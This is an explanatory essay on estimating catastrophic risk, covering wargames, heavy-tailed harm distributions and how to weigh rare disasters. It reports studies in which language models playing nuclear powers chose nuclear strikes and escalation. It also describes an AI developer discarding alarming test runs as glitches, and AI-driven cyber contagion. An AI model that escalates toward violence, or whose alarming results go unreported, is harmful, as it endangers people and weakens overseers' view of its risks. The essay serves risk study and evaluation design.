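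A year later, Cancian and Heginbotham, in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, added nuclear weapons to the game and ran it 15 times. Three runs ended in what they call a nuclear holocaust. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when a Chinese team saw its invasion failing and feared that defeat would threaten Communist Party rule. Some teams then gambled on nuclear weapons to rescue the campaign.

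Seven Chinese teams used nuclear weapons, according to Cancian, but their games ended very differently. In one, China attacked Taiwanese ground forces, the United States destroyed the Chinese troops on the island with eight warheads, and both sides accepted a return to the prewar status quo. In two others, the United States launched large strikes against China's nuclear forces, but China still had enough mobile missiles to destroy several American cities and won a favourable settlement in both games. Other games ended in a ceasefire without nuclear use. The escalation to global nuclear war surprised both the players and the game's designers.

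### What three games out of fifteen can say

Three out of 15 is 20%. If the games were independent draws from a single process, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of invasions followed by catastrophe would run from about 4% to 48%.

Even that wide range rests on doubtful assumptions. Each game had different players, and whether it ended in catastrophe depended on their decisions. The members of the US intelligence community who played China know a lot about Chinese leaders but may not choose as those leaders would. Cancian also explains that the games treated players as operational commanders and kept politics in the background. Real political leaders might use nuclear weapons differently, or hold back out of fear or moral revulsion. He therefore warns that the frequency of nuclear use in the games does not reflect its probability in a real conflict.

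All 15 games also had the same designers and rules. If those rules made nuclear strikes look more useful than they are, every game shared that bias. Playing another hundred games under the same rules would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

Every game also started with the invasion already under way, so the games don't show how likely an invasion is. If 20% of invasions would lead to catastrophe, and the chance of an invasion in a given period were 5%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route in that period would be 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.

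Some outcomes never occur in a wargame because nobody thinks of them. Compton and colleagues recount that Chester Nimitz, who commanded American naval forces in the Pacific in the Second World War, said officers at the Naval War College had played through the war with Japan so often that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks, which nobody had visualised. Suicide attacks would therefore have a frequency of zero in a count of past games, however many had been played.

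A single wargame can usefully show how an outcome might happen, though one game is far too few to estimate its probability. *The Art of War(games)* (Breeze, 2025) describes a Russian game of April 1914 that tested a plan to invade East Prussia with two armies. The officers playing Germany exposed the plan's weakness by using a small force to hold the northern army in place, moving most of their troops south and destroying the other army before help could arrive. Russia used what looked like the same plan in August, and the German army responded in the same way. The Russians suffered more than 120,000 casualties at the battle of Tannenberg and, by Breeze's account, about as many again soon afterwards at the Masurian Lakes.

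### Games played by language models

Wargames with human players need a lot of time and expertise, so few organisers can run the same game hundreds of times. Using language models as players makes that many runs possible, and rare choices become easier to see. However, the results only show how the models behave in a simulation, not how governments would behave.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model lead eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored the severity of each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with non-violent escalation at 12 and violence at 28. They ran each set-up ten times. The table shows the results for a neutral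 scenario, in which no conflict had begun.

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 5.65% | 7.08% |
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-2.0 | 4.79 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 2.58% | 0.20% |

These models are now old, but the table clearly shows how an average can hide extreme actions. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average score of the five, yet it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 never used any violence but scored more than twice as high because it took many more non-violent steps, at 12 points each. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, launched about 20 nuclear strikes per game, compared with about one for GPT-3.5, yet its average score was slightly lower than GPT-3.5's.

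The averages hide this even though Rivera and colleagues weighted the actions by severity. The score is an average over eight countries and 14 days, so a few strikes add little to it. On the published figures, a nuclear strike would have to count for roughly 1,500 points instead of 60 before Llama-2-Chat's average exceeded GPT-4's. Sixty points is only as much as five non-violent escalations, which is hard to defend as a measure of a nuclear strike's harm, though the researchers meant the score to measure escalation.

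The evidence about the rare events is limited. Llama-2-Chat's 0.20% corresponds to about four strikes in ten games, and its margin of error is 0.24 percentage points, so the range includes zero. The researchers also found sudden, unpredictable jumps in escalation. They present the study as a proof of concept and note that people in similar games tend to act more cautiously.

### When an accident starts the war

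In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value, with 1,000 at the top, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

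Payne also built in accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. That model was told about the accident, but its opponent was shown only the action.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, GPT-5.2 twice and Gemini once. Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other, but accidents escalated both to all-out war (1,000). A few footnotes in the paper describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war, but the main text repeatedly attributes these outcomes to accidents.

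Whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini looks more dangerous depends on whether the evaluator counts outcomes or choices. GPT-5.2 started two nuclear wars and Gemini one, but GPT-5.2 didn't choose either of its wars. Accidents escalated actions that were already very dangerous. Choices are better evidence of propensity, but expected harm also includes accidents. To account for both, an evaluator would need a realistic accident rate. Payne describes the rate in his program only as small, but the risk added up over a whole game, and 86% of games had at least one accident.

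GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed with the scenario. It lost every game without a deadline, and its median peak in those games was 175 on the ladder, a level of nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of the time and its median peak was 900. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its overall record of six wins and six losses doesn't show this change. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories, because each scenario had its own story. But a test that used only open-ended scenarios would have missed this escalation almost completely.

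Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often any model would choose nuclear war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected far more data by asking multiple-choice questions instead of running games. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to pick from a fixed list of responses. They varied which country was making the decision, added sentences that raised the pressure in some versions, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced 380,560 responses.

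Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation, but the same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. For one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, 78% of the nuclear answers came from these mixed prompts. Asking each question only once would have missed some of these answers by chance.

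Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on escalation, but its typical answer was a poor guide to its most extreme one. It chose both no escalation (58% of its answers) and nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use. That is good evidence about how it answers these questions but weaker evidence about others, because changing only the country made a large difference. On average, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States.

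The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice questions leave out much of what happens in a crisis. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time. The benchmark also asks each question separately, so one answer doesn't affect the next. In a game, a single extreme move changes the situation for both players, so a choice that makes up less than 2% of separate answers could occur in a much larger share of games.

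### Setting aside an unwelcome result

Organisers can also remove a rare result after it has happened. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US military exercise meant to test new ways of fighting. It lasted three weeks, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people, according to Sean Naylor's *Army Times* report of August 2002, which Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) reprints. The exercise set an American force, Blue, against Red, an enemy similar to Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red.

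Breeze reports that Red used unexpected tactics to sink 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, in the first ten minutes. An umpire ruled that the attack would not have happened, "refloated" the ships and restricted what Red could do. Van Riper then gave up his command. We Are The Mighty's *A Marine Corps general led a fictional Iran against the US military* reports that Red sank a carrier battle group in the first two days. Both timings could be right if a short attack took place early in the exercise, but the ten-minute figure is less certain than the loss of the ships.

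The two sides disagreed about what the exercise had proved. Van Riper told the *Army Times* that it was "almost entirely scripted". In an interview reprinted in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025), he complained that the armed forces were adopting an idea that had "never been truly validated". A spokesman for Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, said it had properly validated all the major concepts, according to iiab.live's *Millennium Challenge 2002*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

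Van Riper's side dominates later accounts, which are not fully independent of him. Breeze relies partly on a memo that Van Riper wrote after the exercise. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, call the exercise a "poster child" for bad design, but Gary Anderson had served on the Red team. The most persuasive evidence against the command is its own review. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in that review that the organisers had constrained free play so that Blue would win in the end.

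The organisers refloated the ships because real forces were taking part and, as Breeze explains, ships that had "sunk" could not have carried out their planned training. That was a good reason to continue the exercise, but Blue's later success was not evidence for the new concepts, because the organisers had restricted the enemy that had just beaten Blue. The organisers were also under pressure to succeed. Van Riper's memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), quotes a briefing from shortly before the exercise in which the head of the command called the exercise the key to military transformation.

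An AI developer makes a similar mistake by dismissing an alarming test run as a glitch and reporting only the reruns. Sometimes the run is a glitch, so developers need to decide in advance what would justify discarding a result, and to publish the results they discard.

Red's attack succeeded once, in 2002, so we can't infer from it how often such an attack would work. Breeze points out that the exercise was too expensive to repeat. The organisers could still have replayed the opening on a tabletop, with no real ships and no limits on Red, to find out whether the attack depended on luck and how Blue might have stopped it.

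## How much of the total harm comes from the largest events?

Measuring how much of the total harm the largest events cause requires a long list of events and the size of each. Researchers have compiled such lists for wars, terrorist attacks and cyber incidents, and in all three a few events account for a large part of the harm.

### Heights and wars

Adult heights cluster around their average. The tallest man on record measured 2.72 metres, about 1.6 times the average, so adding him to a sample of a thousand adults would raise the average by about a millimetre.

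Death tolls from wars are far more unequal. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. The 38 interstate wars since 1946 killed an average of 93,334 each, or about 3.5 million in total, and the Second World War killed nearly five times that total.

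*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) imagines a world where Americans' heights follow the same kind of distribution as the sizes of wars, but the average is still 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would find long runs of tiny people and then, rarely, someone tall enough to change the average sharply.

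### The share held by the top 1%

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the *Pareto distribution*. If θ is the smallest event it covers, the probability that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^a, for x ≥ θ

The number a is the *tail exponent*, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Each time x grows tenfold, the share of events larger than x falls by a factor of 10^a, which is about 32 for a = 1.5 and 16 for a = 1.2. (Papers on war and terrorism usually report the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1. The values of a given here are therefore one lower than the published figures.)

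If a is above 1, the mean is aθ/(a − 1). The largest fraction p of events starts at size θ × p^(−1/a), and the average size of the events above any size t is at/(a − 1). The share of the total that the top fraction p holds is therefore

p × p^(−1/a) = p^((a − 1)/a)

| Tail exponent a | Share of the total in the top 1% | Share in the top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
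| 1.2 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 43% |

When *a* is close to 1, small changes in its value greatly change the share of harm that comes from the largest events. At *a* = 1.2, preventing the smaller half of all events would remove only about 11% of the harm.

### Why small samples usually look too safe

Suppose a = 1.2 and the smallest event has size 1. The true mean is 6, and 46% of it comes from the top 1% of events, those larger than 46. A sample of 50 events has a 60% chance of including none of these. Samples without them average about 3.2, little more than half the true mean.

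The remaining samples include at least one very large event, and some overestimate the average harm by enough to offset the samples that underestimate it. The sample average is therefore correct on average across all possible samples, but most samples give too low a figure. Someone who has seen 50 events and no disaster will probably underestimate the average harm.

If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Every event is still finite, but the average never settles, because eventually an event is large enough to raise it again. With a = 0.7, doubling the number of events multiplies the total by about 2.7, so the average rises by about a third. In a long record, the total is on average only about 3.3 times the largest event. We can't use expected harm to decide which of two such risks is worse, because it is infinite for both.

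### Wars

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a *power law* (the Pareto pattern). His data covered 1820 to 1945. Clauset tested the idea with modern methods on 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. A power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with a = 0.53 (standard error 0.07). If wars keep starting at the same rate and the pattern holds, there is a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years.

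A long quiet period is weak evidence that the risk of very large events has fallen. Ten wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1914 and 1939, but only five began in the next 64 years. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as those 64 years. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before it was statistically distinguishable from luck.

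*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a much longer record of 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015. It counts civilians as well as soldiers and includes mass killings by dictatorships. For conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties, its estimate corresponds to a ≈ 0.67.

Many of the older figures are very uncertain. Estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb warn that the usual figure of 13 million could be ten times too high. Historians also group separate campaigns under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, which makes single events look larger than they were.

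To check whether these problems mattered, Cirillo and Taleb drew each death toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, and in other tests they left out some conflicts. The exponent hardly changed. Resampling can't correct an error that all the sources share, such as chroniclers exaggerating large wars more than small ones. But the conflicts since 1500 give a similar exponent, about 0.71, so the ancient figures aren't responsible for the heavy tail.

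### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism has a lighter tail than war and a much larger dataset. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968, which killed an average of 4.35 people each. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, about 7% of the deaths from all the attacks.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) extended the record to 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and found a ≈ 1.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people. At that exponent, the deadliest 1% of those attacks would account for about 27% of the deaths. They also estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack on the scale of 11 September during those four decades, so an attack that large was plausible given the rest of the record.

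### Cyber incidents

The newest estimate for cyber incidents comes from *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents that hit at least two organisations. It found more than 150. Four of these, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, were already known to have cost the economy roughly a billion dollars or more. Incidents became five to seven times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, which corresponds to an exponent of a ≈ 0.70 to 0.85.

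Henderson and colleagues measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year, because insurance payouts don't show the full economic loss. Victim counts are only loosely related to economic loss. CDK Global, one of the four billion-dollar incidents, ranked seventh by victims. If incidents with twice as many victims tend to cost more than twice as much, the tail of losses is heavier than the tail of victim counts. By extrapolation, Henderson and colleagues expect an incident 100 times larger than any in their data about once every 206 years. They estimate it would cost $100 billion to $250 billion, which they consider catastrophic but not extraordinary by the standards of other kinds of insurance.

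Most earlier research also found very heavy tails. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated a = 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in each breach. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly had infinite-mean distributions, regardless of business sector. In the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), which covered only very large incidents, the NotPetya malware caused $3.5 billion of damage, nearly 20% of the total.

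But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found a finite mean in complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police force. The data sources may explain part of the disagreement, since public databases tend to pick up large incidents that made the news, while police complaints include many small ones. Cyber losses are clearly very unequal, but whether a is above or below 1 depends on which incidents the researchers count.

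### Power law or lognormal?

A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, can also produce such data. It can have a heavy tail too, but its mean is always finite, and very large events eventually become much rarer than under a power law.

Pareto and lognormal distributions are hard to tell apart within the range of most records. For example, the Pareto distribution with a = 1.2 and a smallest event of 1 gives the same chances of exceeding 10 and 100 as a suitably chosen lognormal. But the Pareto makes an event above 1,000 about three times as likely, and an event above 10,000 more than thirty times as likely. The largest 1% of events account for 46% of the total harm under the Pareto and 39% under the lognormal. The choice of distribution therefore affects the estimated chance of an unprecedented event more than the estimated concentration of harm.

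Clauset and colleagues rejected the lognormal distribution in their original terrorism study, but Clauset and Woodard later found that the data couldn't distinguish it from a power law. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) points out that Clauset and Woodard's forecasts of the probability of another attack on the scale of 11 September in 2012–2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the distribution they used and how often they assumed attacks would happen.

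### Real losses have a ceiling

The true mean harm from wars or cyberattacks must be finite, whatever the exponent, because a war can't kill more people than are alive and a cyberattack can't destroy more wealth than exists. One could therefore object that an infinite-mean model allows for impossibly large harms. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that financial losses are finite but argue that these models often fit the data better over the range that matters.

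Most of the total harm still comes from the largest events if the maximum possible size is very high. Suppose war deaths follow a Pareto distribution with a = 2/3 that starts at 25,000 and stops at 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015. The mean is now finite, but the top 1% of wars still account for about 86% of the deaths. If the maximum were 7.2 million, they would account for only about 19%. The objection is therefore strong if something stops events from growing soon after they become large, but weak if the only limit is the world's population.

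Cirillo and Taleb capped the possible deaths from a conflict at the world population. They scaled past conflicts to today's population and estimated that the true mean was about two to three times the average in the record, depending on the smallest conflict they included. Raising the cap from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increased one estimate only from 36.9 million to 40.4 million deaths. However, these estimates assume that the same pattern continues far beyond the deadliest conflict in the data, which killed about 19% of the people then alive. The real limit may be well below the world population, but we can't tell from the record.

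### What makes a tail heavy

Suppose the harm from an event is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be 1 or 10. In one case out of 32, all five are 10 and the harm is 100,000. These cases account for 62% of the total harm. If the factors were added instead, these cases would account for less than 6%.

Wars appear to grow by multiplication. Clauset and colleagues measured how wars' yearly death tolls changed from one year to the next between 1946 and 2008. Each extra year of war brought a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would grow at least tenfold. When the researchers simulated wars without these changes, they couldn't reproduce the real distribution of sizes. Very large civil wars tended to shrink again, perhaps because one country has only so many people and resources, but large wars between states showed no such tendency. The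 evidence on interstate wars is weaker, because the yearly data covered few of them and the researchers had to adapt their civil-war model to fit them.

**Contagion.** If each infected computer infects R others on average, and R is below 1, the average outbreak reaches 1/(1 − R) computers, which is 2 for R = 0.5 and 100 for R = 0.99. As R approaches 1, most outbreaks still die out quickly, but a few become very large. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) applies a model from epidemiology to a portfolio of insured firms. In this model, extreme daily losses become more likely as the outbreak becomes more severe.

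A power line shuts down when its load passes a threshold, and the load then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload too. One threshold produces a sudden jump in damage, but a heavy tail requires a chain of thresholds, so that some failures stop at the first line and others spread across a region.

### Which of these apply to AI?

Many harms from AI probably have thin tails. A wrong answer to one user's question usually affects only that user, and a million such errors add up without one causing another. For these harms, the average error rate is a reasonable guide to the total.

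Harm from misuse of a capable system is more likely to be the product of several factors multiplied together. The damage from an automated cyberattack depends on how many copies of the system are running, how many targets each copy reaches, how much each target loses and how long it takes someone to stop the attack. But these factors may partly offset each other, since an attack on thousands of companies is likely to attract attention sooner than an attack on one. A developer can also switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though not copies that other people have downloaded.

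Contagion is plausible wherever AI systems can spread malicious code or pass instructions to each other. A flaw in a widely used model wouldn't need to spread to cause widespread harm. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that a single compromised AI algorithm could affect millions of users at once. Thresholds matter most when AI can reach systems where one failure can already trigger others, such as power grids and payment networks.

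Researchers can't check these arguments about mechanisms, or estimate a tail exponent for harm from AI, because there is no long record of AI losses. Even for cyber risk in general, the American Academy of Actuaries considers data on past losses too sparse to estimate the extremes, partly because some victims hide their losses. AI systems also change so quickly that losses from older models may not be representative of losses from newer ones. Statistical methods can estimate how often a language model will produce a rare output, but not how much damage that output would do.

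A short record of AI losses wouldn't be enough to determine how much of the harm comes from the largest events. The standard error of an estimated tail exponent is roughly a/√n, where a is the estimate and n is the number of events. With ten serious AI losses and an estimate of 1.2, that is about 0.38. The true value could easily be 1.6, where the top 1% of events hold about 18% of the harm, or 0.8, where the mean is infinite unless there is a ceiling. For now, an evaluator who assigns severities to AI capabilities has to use an exponent estimated from another kind of harm, and should show how the results change with a different exponent.

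## Should a small chance of catastrophe count for more than its expected harm?

A *risk-neutral* evaluator ranks dangers only by expected harm, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths. Some critics think this gives rare catastrophes too little weight, and others think it gives them too much.

### The risk-neutral view

The best argument for risk neutrality is that it tends to save more lives over many decisions. Suppose a safety agency can either prevent 12 certain deaths or remove a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, and faces the same choice a thousand times with independent risks. If it always prevents the certain deaths, it saves 12,000 people. If it always removes the 1% risk, it saves 10,000 on average.

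A risk-neutral evaluator can still treat large disasters as especially bad, as long as the severity estimate includes the extra harm that comes from their scale. A thousand deaths in one night may overwhelm hospitals and leave a town unable to run itself, so they can do more than a thousand times as much harm as one death. But once the severity estimate includes these effects, adding extra weight for them would count them twice.

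The argument from many decisions fails if a single loss can end the series. A 1% chance of human extinction each year becomes a 63% chance over a century, and good luck in other years can't make up for extinction. A risk-neutral evaluator can reply that the severity of extinction includes the loss of everything valuable that would have happened afterwards. That is consistent, but it makes the severity so large that even a tiny chance of extinction may dominate the calculation.

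### Averaging the worst cases

Banks long relied on *value at risk*, the loss they expect to exceed only in a given share of cases, such as the worst 5%. *Conditional value at risk* is the average loss within that worst share. A steady AI system might cause 10 units of harm every year, while an erratic one might have a 99% chance each year of causing none and a 1% chance of causing 1,000.

| | Steady system | Erratic system |
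|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | 10 | 10 |
| Value at risk (5%) | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (worst 5%) | 10 | 200 |

The disaster makes up one fifth of the erratic system's worst 5% of outcomes and the rest are harmless, so the average harm across that 5% is 200. Value at risk makes this system look safe because its disaster is rarer than the cut-off.

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath pointed out that value at risk can also penalise a bank for spreading its risks. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans of 100, each with a 4% chance of total loss. At the 5% level, each loan has a value at risk of zero, but the pair has a value at risk of 100, because the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%. Conditional value at risk doesn't have this problem. It is 80 for each loan and about 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160. In 2016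 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, adopted conditional value at risk in its rules on trading losses, under the name *expected shortfall*.

A bank has a practical reason to focus on the worst cases, because it needs enough capital to survive its bad days. That reason is weaker for a regulator who wants to reduce total harm, because conditional value at risk leaves out harm outside the worst share of cases. The measure is also risk-neutral within that share, so a 0.1% chance of 10,000 units would still score 200. The score depends on the cut-off too. If only the worst 1% of cases count, the erratic system's score rises from 200 to 1,000.

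### How much rarer should a deadlier accident be?

Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites often use *frequency-number curves*. For each number N, the curve gives the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line, and the curve should stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, defines the line partly by a base point C, which is the limit for accidents that kill at least one person, and a slope, α:

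F(N) ≤ C / N^α

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. An accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare if the slope is −1, and a hundred times as rare if it is −2.

A slope of −1 is risk-neutral because, for a plant exactly on the line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people cause the same expected number of deaths per year as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000. With a slope of −2, the larger accidents are allowed to cause only a tenth as many expected deaths as the smaller ones.

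Britain and Hong Kong have used a slope of −1. The Netherlands chose −2 for industrial sites, with C = 10⁻³. Public aversion to large death tolls motivated the steeper line, according to *Flood risk evaluation*, another textbook chapter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the Dutch nuclear limit as 10⁻⁵/N² per year for accidents that kill 10 × N people, which is the same line written differently. The British limit is one accident in 5,000 years for 50 or more deaths. Extending it at slope −1 gives a limit of one in 100,000 years for 1,000 deaths, while the Dutch line allows one in a billion years.

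Opponents of the steeper line argue that it values a life more if other people die in the same accident. A regulator who follows it may spend money on preventing one large accident when the same money would have saved more people elsewhere. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also questioned whether the public wants such a rule. They found that people's reactions depend heavily on what an accident suggests about future danger, so no formula based only on the number of deaths captures those reactions.

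Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to limit lines of any slope because such lines can lead to inconsistent and unreasonable conclusions. For example, under a line with slope −1 and C = 0.01, a plant whose only possible accident kills ten people and occurs 1.1 times per 1,000 years fails with 0.011 expected deaths a year, while a plant that lies exactly on the line for every size up to 1,000 deaths passes with about 0.075. Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility instead. A regulator who thinks that 100 deaths together are more than ten times as bad as ten can include that judgement in the disutility figures, where everyone can see it.

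### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Lara Buchak, a philosopher, argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes even after measuring their severity correctly. For a gamble with one bad and one good outcome, her formula is

value = u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)]

Here u measures how good each outcome is, p is the probability of the good outcome, and r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². A 5% chance of losing 10,000 units is then worth −10,000 + 0.95² × 10,000 = −975, compared with −500 when r(p) = p.

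Buchak's theory can explain a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility. Buchak's theory favours both choices if r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The certain $1 million is then worth 1 and the gamble 0.990, while the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.020 and the 11% chance of $1 million 0.012.

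The main reply is that these preferences violate the *independence* principle, which says that a part shared by both options shouldn't change the choice between them. In each pair, the two options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, and once that is removed, the two pairs present the same choice. People who violate the principle can also have reason to turn down free information before a decision. Buchak accepts that this is sometimes rational, but it would be an awkward implication for safety testing.

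Even if Buchak is right, the extra weight may be modest. With r(p) = p², a small chance of catastrophe counts for at most twice its expected harm, however severe the catastrophe is. A more cautious r could raise that limit. Buchak has argued that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. That supports caution about public risks, but people may disagree about which attitudes are reasonable.

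### Weitzman, Nordhaus and catastrophic climate change

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) reached a much stronger conclusion without giving up expected utility. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* starts from the standard assumption that losses hurt more as people become poorer. In a numerical illustration, he sets relative risk aversion, which measures how steeply this happens, to 2. If consumption falls from 1 to C, the loss of utility is then proportional to 1/C − 1. Losing half of consumption lowers utility by 1 unit, and losing 99% lowers it by 99.

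The argument also relies on uncertainty about how far outcomes spread around the average, which scientists estimate from limited data. Averaging over narrow and wide bell curves to account for this uncertainty produces a heavy tail, even though each curve has a thin one. As disasters get larger, their probability then falls only as a power of their scale, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. Without some limit on losses, society should be willing to give up almost anything to make the future safer. Weitzman calls this result the *dismal theorem*.

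Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how much the estimated chance of extreme warming depends on the tail of the distribution. He compared two distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases, both of which gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The heavy-tailed one gave a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, about 20,000 times the thin-tailed one's 7 in 10 million. He also criticised how standard models measured severity. In one formula, warming of 10°C reduced world output by only 19%. If that loss occurred two centuries from now, it would be equivalent to cutting annual growth from 2% to 1.9% over that period.

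William Nordhaus, whose climate model used that damage formula for much smaller temperature changes, replied that the dismal theorem depends on very strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid we could deflect for $10 trillion. Because Weitzman's utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad, it implies that we should pay even if the chance of impact were 10⁻²⁰ or far smaller. Nordhaus thinks we should treat such an outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad.

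Nordhaus also tested whether economic disasters have a heavy enough tail to make the expected loss of utility infinite. If the factor by which consumption shrinks has tail exponent a, this requires relative risk aversion of at least a + 1. Using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated an exponent of about 4.2 for falls above roughly 15% and 2.4 for falls above 70%. Even the lower exponent would require risk aversion of at least 3.4. However, these were collapses of single countries that could still trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world, so they are weak evidence about a global catastrophe.

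Weitzman had anticipated the objection about infinity. Setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall makes the result finite, but the result may then depend on where the floor is. With a relative risk aversion of 2, and if society values its survival as people typically value their own lives, Weitzman puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption. The floor is lower if society places a higher value on civilisation. An analysis that stops at moderate losses can therefore miss most of the expected harm.

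Nordhaus's most useful suggestion is to repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer events included and see whether the best policy keeps changing. For building codes, one might start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then go to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance from the fault soon stops changing, even rarer earthquakes don't matter for that decision. A large expected loss also doesn't justify a policy that can't reduce it. In a later article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concludes that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

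### When tiny probabilities take over

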